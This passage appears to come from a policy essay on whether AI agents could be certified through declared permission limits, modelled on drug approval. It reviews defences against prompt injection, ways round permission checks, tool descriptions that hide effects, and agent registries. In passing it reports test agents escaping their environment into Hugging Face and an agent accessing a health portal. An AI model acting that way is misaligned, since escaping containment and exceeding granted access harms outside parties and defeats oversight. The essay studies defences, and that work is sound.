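| Agent-C with GPT-5 | Compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% | Rose from 66.1% to 70.6% |
| Muruaga's design on AgentDojo | Data theft fell from 75–100% to 0%, and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1% | 8.6 and 13.9 points lower in two settings |
| Zhu and Wang's design on their own tasks | 40 unsafe drafts accepted in 198 risky or ambiguous trials, none carried out | 0 of 108 ordinary trials finished without review |

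The rows aren't comparable. To get through Progent, an attack has to fool the model and then pass the check. Muruaga inserted the harmful call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the model had already been fooled. That test is harder, and better for a certifier, because the result doesn't depend on how easily the current model is fooled.

Agent-C reaches 100% because it is designed to block any call that breaks a rule. The finding that blocking didn't reduce the number of completed tasks is still useful. Part of the increase may be because Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the rules.

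Most of the attacks that beat Progent on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Hand-written rules cut successful attacks to zero, but writing them is error-prone, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out in its assessment of Progent. The automatic rules did well even though, in the main tests, the software approved every update that widened them without asking anyone. Only 6% of updates did so.

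Better models also reduce the problem. Without protection, only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, and Progent cut that to 0.5%. A shop that handles thousands of complaints a day would still want the check.

Zhu and Wang's results look much worse. None of the 108 ordinary tasks finished without review, and only 36 produced a draft that a person could approve. In a separate test, models identified the kind of action a user wanted 73% to 85% of the time, but the exact records it should cover only 18% to 58% of the time. Turning a loose request into precise limits seems to be the weakest step. The refund shop can mostly avoid this step because its agent's limits are the same for every customer, so a person can write them once.

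The checking program also has to handle simultaneous requests. If two copies of the agent request a refund on the same order at the same instant, both requests could be checked against the old total before either updates it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, tested a single-use permission for a money transfer by trying to use it 32 times at once. In each of 100 trials, exactly one attempt succeeded. The researchers, who work for a security company, say that passing their tests wouldn't show that the request reflects what the person wanted, that the evidence is true, that no other route to the money exists, or that the result is right.

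### Agents that operate a whole computer

Some agents look at a picture of the screen and use a mouse and keyboard instead of a specific tool, such as one for refunds. This lets them work with almost any program a person can. A list of permitted clicks and keystrokes would be nearly useless for such an agent, because the same click in the same place might open a photo or confirm that the user wants to erase a disk. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adds that the screen can change between the check on a click and the click itself.

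An agent can often reach the same result in several ways, as *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out. To delete a customer's record, it might click a button, type a command, call the database directly or write a script. A rule against clicking the button leaves the other three ways open. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this as a gap between the level at which people write a policy and the level at which a computer can enforce it. "Don't share customer data" is easy to write, but an operating system controls files and programs and has no category for customers.

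A declaration for this kind of agent would have to limit what the agent can reach and how much damage it can do:

| Limit | Example | What enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts | A separate login that can read invoices but not approve them | The accounting system |
| Network destinations | Three named websites | A firewall |
| Spending | A prepaid card with $200 on it | The card issuer |
| Reversibility | Backups the agent can't reach, and a one-day hold on payments | The backup system and the bank |

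None of these requires anyone to interpret a click. Separate logins need websites to cooperate. If the agent uses its owner's ordinary password, a website may be unable to tell which of them is acting. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose that a website should have to admit a certified agent if the user can revoke its access and the agent stays within the user's permissions, obeys rate limits and can be audited. The website could still refuse any other agent. Their case rests on an economic model and invented figures, so it shows why such a rule might help, but not by how much.

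The four limits leave a lot unspecified. If one of the three permitted websites is a webmail service, the agent can send a file to anyone, and the firewall detects only a connection to that service. A spending limit doesn't stop the agent from agreeing to a contract, and restoring a backup doesn't recall an email the agent has sent. None of the limits covers what the agent says to people. The limits can also fail, as OpenAI's did before its test agents broke into Hugging Face.

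Some researchers try to constrain the agent's plan instead. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), one model writes the whole plan from the user's request before any model looks at the screen. The plan includes branches, such as what to do if a password prompt appears. A second model then reads the screen and answers the questions in the plan. Text on a web page can't add a step to the plan, but a misleading page could still produce a wrong answer and send the agent down the wrong branch. The design therefore includes an extra check on the second model's answers, and the agent stops if the check detects an attack.

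An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker. *Visual Authority Drift* (2026) finds that the layout of choices on a screen can be enough to cause this, much as a bright "accept all" button influences people. With a safeguard, three agents made the correct choice about permissions in 96–100% of cases and still completed 98–100% of their tasks. That is a good result for an assistant that somebody is watching, but at 96%, an agent that makes hundreds of such choices a day would still get several wrong.

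### Declared permissions on phones

Phone apps offer the longest record of software that declares what it may do. In *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues analysed 940 Android apps and found that about a third requested permissions they didn't need. Many of the developers seemed to be trying to request as few permissions as possible, but the documentation didn't make clear which ones each function required. An unneeded permission does no harm until an attacker takes over the app or a bug causes the app to use it. The refund agent's unneeded permission to change bank details is the same kind of mistake.

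Users didn't catch these mistakes. In a 2012 study, Felt and other colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when they installed an app, and only 3% of people in an online survey correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. A declaration for agents should therefore be written for a program or a certifier, because customers at the refund shop won't read it.

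Android enforces its permissions, so an app that hasn't declared the camera can't use it. The privacy labels in Apple's app store are weaker declarations, because developers write them and the phone doesn't enforce them. In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared the labels with how apps behaved. Of the apps labelled as collecting no data, about 80% contained a tracking library, and more than two-thirds contacted a known tracking company's servers when first opened. Neither fact proves that an app collected personal data, but it is hard to believe that most of those labels were accurate.

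### Tools that do more than they say

Descriptions of agents' tools are closer to Apple's labels than to Android's permissions. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard in which a server describes each tool in ordinary language. The model chooses tools based on these descriptions, without access to the tools' code.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared 19,200 descriptions with the code they describe and found that 9.93% didn't match. They illustrate the problem with a weather tool that also saves the city the user asked about, updates a profile of the user and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have had innocent reasons for these extra actions, but they would not be visible to the user or the model.

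Most of the mismatches are less worrying than that. Typically, a tool's description included something that its code didn't do, which causes failures rather than leaks. A language model compared the descriptions with the code, so the 9.93% includes some of the model's mistakes. Tools with undeclared effects matter most to a certifier, because a rule that allows "look up the weather" would also allow those effects.

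MCP also lets developers attach optional safety labels to a tool, for example to say that it only reads data or that it may destroy some. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from a registry of 24,135 and found that 58.8% of their tools omitted the labels. The share was 41.5% in a hand-picked sample, so studies of well-known tools probably understate how often labels are missing.

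Skills are add-ons containing instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. A skill may include a list called "allowed-tools". *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), which examined 6,309 skills in a marketplace, explains that the tools on this list are approved in advance. In at least one major agent, listing a tool lets the agent use it without asking for confirmation, and unlisted tools remain available, so the list doesn't limit the agent, though it is easy to misread that way. Most of what these skills can do doesn't appear anywhere that a user or the marketplace could inspect before installation.

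*SkillGuard* (2026) proposes giving each skill a manifest, like an Android app's, that lists the permissions it may need, such as reading source code or starting a new process. While the agent runs, software would match each tool call to one of these permissions and apply the policy for it. The permissions wouldn't depend on tool names, so a manifest could stay the same when the tools change. If skill developers behave like Android developers, many manifests will list more permissions than the skills need, and somebody will still have to question them.

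### What a certifier could check today

A certifier could check a lot about the refund agent in a few days. It could confirm that the model has no password of its own and that every route to the payment service passes through the checking program. It could also compare the shop's installed rules with its declared ones. Then, as Muruaga did, it could send forbidden calls straight to the program without waiting for the model to make them. These might include a $51 refund, a refund on another customer's order, a second refund on order 17, two simultaneous refunds, and a hundred small refunds, each from a separate chat.

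Such tests show more about the program than they would about the model. After 300,000 runs without a failure, a model's failure rate could still be 1 in 100,000. A rule like "at most $50" gives the same result for the same call every time, and a solver can prove that the rules allow no refund above $50, whatever the other inputs are. The proof holds only if the payment service works as described, so the certifier would need to read or test that service's code too.

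A solver would also make updates easier. If it shows that a new version of the rules allows nothing the old version blocked, the shop could install that version without a new filing. A planned change that allows previously blocked actions would go back to the certifier.

The certifier would know much less about how the agent behaves within its limits. The $40 refund for an empty box passes every check above. Tests of the agent's judgement can find some of these problems, but they cover less than a certifier would want. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, used structured descriptions of finance, insurance and healthcare and their rules to generate 1,800 test scenarios for agents in those industries. The scenarios covered 48.3% of 125 legal requirements, compared with 33.1% for a common alternative that builds tests around imaginary users.

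They also describe an agent that screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank in a trial run. It missed two matches with the United Nations sanctions list because a rule for converting names dropped the accents from Vietnamese ones. A limit on the agent's actions wouldn't have caught this, because the bank wanted the agent to be able to look up names and report when it found no match.

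## Whether agents meet the conditions that make drug approval workable

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that drug approval relies on: an identifiable product, identifiable firms, tests that measure known risks, visible testing, visible development, and an industry that a regulator can oversee. They doubt that frontier AI models meet these conditions yet, but don't rule out that they could later. They didn't ask whether agents meet them. A declared agent is a particular model with particular tools in a particular setting, like the refund agent with its three tools and $50 limit. It may fit the conditions better than its underlying model does.

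### The product and the sponsor

A regulator has to define what it is approving. For drugs, that is the molecule, which is the same in every pill, so FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone could define an AI model so neatly. Other companies can retrain a model slightly or add software that gives it new abilities, and it is unclear when the result becomes a new product that needs its own approval. If a test reveals a danger in one version, the regulator also has to work out which other versions share it.

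For a narrow agent, a declaration solves much of this problem because it can name the model version, the tools and the rules, so that any change either falls under an agreed plan or needs a new filing. But if a platform offers ten optional tools and a choice of three models, its customers can still build 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 different agents, and a good record for one may be weak evidence about another. A certifier would do better to approve a few standard combinations. Zhang and Xu would also make each certificate specific to a task, so that permission to compare products wouldn't include permission to buy one.

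A declaration defines an agent much less well if the agent writes and runs its own programs, because naming its tools hardly limits what it can do.

The regulator also has to know whom to hold responsible. In medicine that is the sponsor, the firm that submits the application for approval, which need not be the firm that discovered the molecule. Sponsors are rarely hard to identify, since drug development is expensive and a firm has to name itself to claim a patent. The makers of frontier models are well known too, but Carpenter and Ezell warn that cheaper methods could let many small organisations build or alter such models.

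The refund agent has an obvious sponsor because the shop is a business with an account at a payment service, but home-built agents often have no obvious sponsor. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* gives the example of OpenClaw, open-source agent software that people can run on their own computers with any model they like. If the model is open-weight (anyone can download it), somebody may have retrained it or merged it with another model. Then even the model's maker is hard to identify, and only the person who started the agent resembles a sponsor.

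### Known risks and visible tests

Drug researchers know where to look for most side effects. Many drugs strain the liver, so researchers have developed standard ways to measure liver damage, and a whole branch of cancer medicine studies what cancer drugs do to the heart. Carpenter and Ezell think the catastrophic risks of AI are very different, because people can't assign probabilities to some of them and haven't imagined others. Even a deliberately harsh test covers only what its designers thought of. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, stress tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell count the difficulty of anticipating AI's risks among the greatest obstacles to an FDA for AI.

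A narrow agent does better on this condition because its tools limit the kinds of harm it can do, while the kinds of harm a general agent can do are open-ended. The refund agent can lose the shop's money, show one customer another customer's order, or send a misleading email, all of which can be counted. But these harms can happen in many ways, as the empty-box fraud shows, and a declaration doesn't list those ways.

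Drug testing is also hard to hide. Every drug under study in the United States must have investigational new drug status, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians take part in the trials. An agent's maker, by contrast, can run 300,000 simulated refunds overnight on its own computers without anyone else knowing. It can also repeat a test until it gets the result it wants. If a bad agent has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a maker that runs the test ten times has a 65% chance of at least one pass to show the certifier. The certifier could prevent this by running the test itself, which is far more practical for an agent than for a drug.

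In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much outsiders can learn about agents. They chose 30 widely used agents from 95 candidates and searched for public information about each, up to the end of 2025. Their questions included eight on safety for each agent, 240 in all. They found no public information for 135 of these (56%). That share was highest for agents that automate business tasks (66%) and lowest for chat assistants (44%).

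Only four of the 30 agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than just its underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for three agents and published ability test scores for nine, often without safety test results.

A company that publishes nothing may still have tested its agent carefully. FDA relies on confidential dossiers, and a certifier with similar access to company files might find much more than these researchers did. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The sample leaves out narrow agents like the shop's and agents that companies use only internally.

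### Building an agent unseen

New drugs are hard to sell in secret because insurers generally pay only for drugs on approved lists, and police and drug agencies look for illegal manufacturing. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators might similarly detect the training of a frontier model, because it needs so much computing power that data centre owners could notice. Agents are harder to detect because a programmer can build one in an afternoon by connecting an existing model to a payment service, which takes hardly any computing power.

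An agent has to use other people's systems to get anything done, and those systems could check for a declaration if they could detect that an agent was using them, but often they can't. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI for 21 of the 30 agents they examined. Six agents presented themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that websites could verify where they came from.

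Even this check would miss an agent used only inside the company that built it. Regulators can also learn late about public products. Loosemore (2026) reports in *Latest Agentic Score* that in November 2026 the UK's four main digital regulators complained that firms launching personal AI agents had not always talked to them early or openly.

### Whom to certify

Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with fairly few firms. Drug approval also works better because doctors control how patients use most approved drugs. Models meet the first condition, since nearly all the agents in the index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, but agents don't, because an enormous number of businesses could deploy one.

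Certifying only the model makers may not be enough, because they don't know which tools each shop has connected to its agent. Staufer and colleagues argue that an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies affect its safety as well as its model, and that documents about the model alone may give regulators and buyers false assurance. Checking the models is still useful, because a fault in one model family could affect thousands of agents at once. Staufer and colleagues also accept that the concentration of agents on a few families could make evaluation simpler.

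Three parties often share control of an agent. HubSpot, a business software company, lets its customers build agents from templates, and these agents run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee every way its customers will use the agents, and those customers have no way to inspect the model. Carpenter and Ezell add that businesses deploying models may lack the expertise, money and inside information to test them thoroughly.

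Drug regulation partly solves this problem by letting the supplier of a drug ingredient file confidential data with FDA, which a drug company can then refer to in its own application without seeing it. A model maker could file its safety tests with the certifier in the same way. The shop would be the sponsor, because it chooses the permissions, but it would have to supply evidence only about its own tools, rules and setting. A shop that used a certified template without changes would have very little to file. But if the regulator withdrew its acceptance of a model, every agent built on it would need a replacement at once.

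### Telling one agent from another

A batch number on a packet of pills lets a regulator trace bad pills to the factory that made them. Agents are much harder to trace, because they can copy themselves, split up a job, combine with other agents and disappear. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a user who lets an agent speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI visits, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

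Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identification, which ties each action to a responsible person, from thick identification, which separates agents by their goals. Thick identification is meant to let the law penalise an agent directly when no human could reasonably have prevented the harm.

Thick identification makes it hard to decide what counts as one agent. The 17 copies could count as one agent or as 17. An agent may gradually get a new model, new instructions and new memories, and nobody can say at what point it becomes a different agent. Comparing behaviour doesn't settle whether two copies are the same agent, because they can act alike while pursuing different goals.

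Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An agent could act for it only with a digital certificate, and a public registry would record what each certificate allowed, for example deals of up to $10,000 in one market until a certain date. A deal outside those limits would fail, like a card payment over the credit limit. The A-corp would lose money if its agents did harm, so the agents in charge would have a reason not to give unreliable agents its certificates. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary use to be enough, so they would require agents to register for significant public-facing actions, and businesses to check the registration.

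This scheme assumes that agents will respond to the threat of losing money roughly as companies do. It also assumes that an agent without money can't get the computing power it needs. That may usually be true, but an agent that can steal passwords may be able to steal computing power too.

Certifying what agents may do usually requires little information about each agent's identity. If every copy of the refund agent has to use the shop's one payment account, the payment service can total their refunds without knowing how many copies there are. It therefore makes sense to declare limits for each account rather than for each agent. Account limits don't work for an agent that can open new accounts for itself.

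Most existing and planned AI registers are designed to record only basic identifying information. The EU's register of high-risk systems records that a system exists and who provides it, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Teige's *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026) reports that Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November 2026 that would let people register a code for software acting on their behalf. At first, only individuals could register, and each could register only one agent. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) describes fears that the scheme would create security risks and fail to meet its goals.

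*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three levels of registration for agents. The lowest gives an agent a unique identifier, and the highest requires a surety bond, which would help pay for harm the agent caused if its owner couldn't.

China's plans come closest to a declaration. In May 2026, three government bodies issued guidelines that call for exploring registration platforms, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The platforms would hold agents' "capability declarations" and let people look up the agents' developers and compliance certificates. In sensitive sectors, regulators would decide where agents may operate and could require filing, testing and recalls. Office and entertainment agents would rely mostly on self-assessment and platform rules. These plans are close to the third position, though the declarations may list what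 an agent is able to do rather than what it is permitted to do.

The United States had no federal law on AI identity as of April 2026, according to *AI Identity* (2026). NIST's February paper on how to identify agents received more than 600 responses, and NIST is now planning a project to demonstrate how to do it (Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

### Harm before deployment

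A rule that applies at deployment does not prevent harm before then. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug usually sits on a shelf and hurts nobody, whereas someone could steal an unreleased AI model and use it. An agent can also do damage during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

Drug law deals with a similar problem by requiring the FDA's permission before human trials begin. A comparable rule could require a permit before an agent first deals with real customers or outside systems. A shop, for example, could test its agent freely with invented customers and a fake payment service. Before trying it on real customers, the shop would file a short plan with a low cap on refunds.

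The parallel is weaker for an agent whose maker is testing its ability to hack. A drug can't leave the laboratory by itself, but OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment. OpenAI hadn't planned any contact with outside systems, so a rule based on planned contact wouldn't have required a permit. The rule would have to depend on what the agent could do if it escaped. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses already work this way, using stricter containment for the more dangerous ones. A permit for a hacking test could specify which networks the agent can reach, which passwords are stored nearby, who monitors the test, and when they must stop it. The people at risk in a drug trial have agreed to take part, but Hugging Face didn't know that a test was under way.

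Carpenter and Ezell ask whether approval should start even earlier, with large training runs or the operation of large data centres. They also think international agreement matters more for AI than for drugs, because harm from AI can spread so easily. Australia, for example, plans to let a new regulator penalise frontier AI companies that want to operate there, after an AI agent accessed files in a government health portal in June (EconoTimes' *Australia Proposes AI Regulator With Penalty Powers After OpenAI Portal Access* (2026)). The regulator would have little power over a developer that doesn't want to operate in Australia.

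The table shows how well two kinds of agent meet each condition. The narrow agent has a few tools and works for an identifiable business, while the general agent can browse the web and run its own programs. The condition in the last row is not on Carpenter and Ezell's list.

| Condition | Narrow agent | General agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifiable product | Met, if the declaration names the model version, tools and rules | Partly met, because the declaration can name the parts but hardly limits what they can do together |
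| Identifiable firm | Met, because the business has a payment account and a legal identity | Partly met, because the large makers are known but many home-built agents have no obvious sponsor |
| Tests that measure known risks | Partly met, because people can count lost money and leaked files but can't foresee every trick | Unmet, because nobody can list the possible harms |
| Visible testing | Partly met, because makers test in private but a certifier can cheaply repeat the tests | Unmet, because most makers publish little and a certifier can't recreate every use |
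| Visible development | Partly met, because nobody sees the agent being built but the payment service can demand a declaration | Unmet, because people can run agents at home or inside a company, and some agents pass for ordinary browsers |
| Industry structure that supports oversight | Partly met, because there are few model families but a huge number of deploying businesses | Partly met, because a few companies make the leading models but anyone can download open-weight ones |
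| Control of harm during testing | Met, if the shop uses a fake payment service and then a low cap on refunds | Unmet, because a capable agent may escape from the test |
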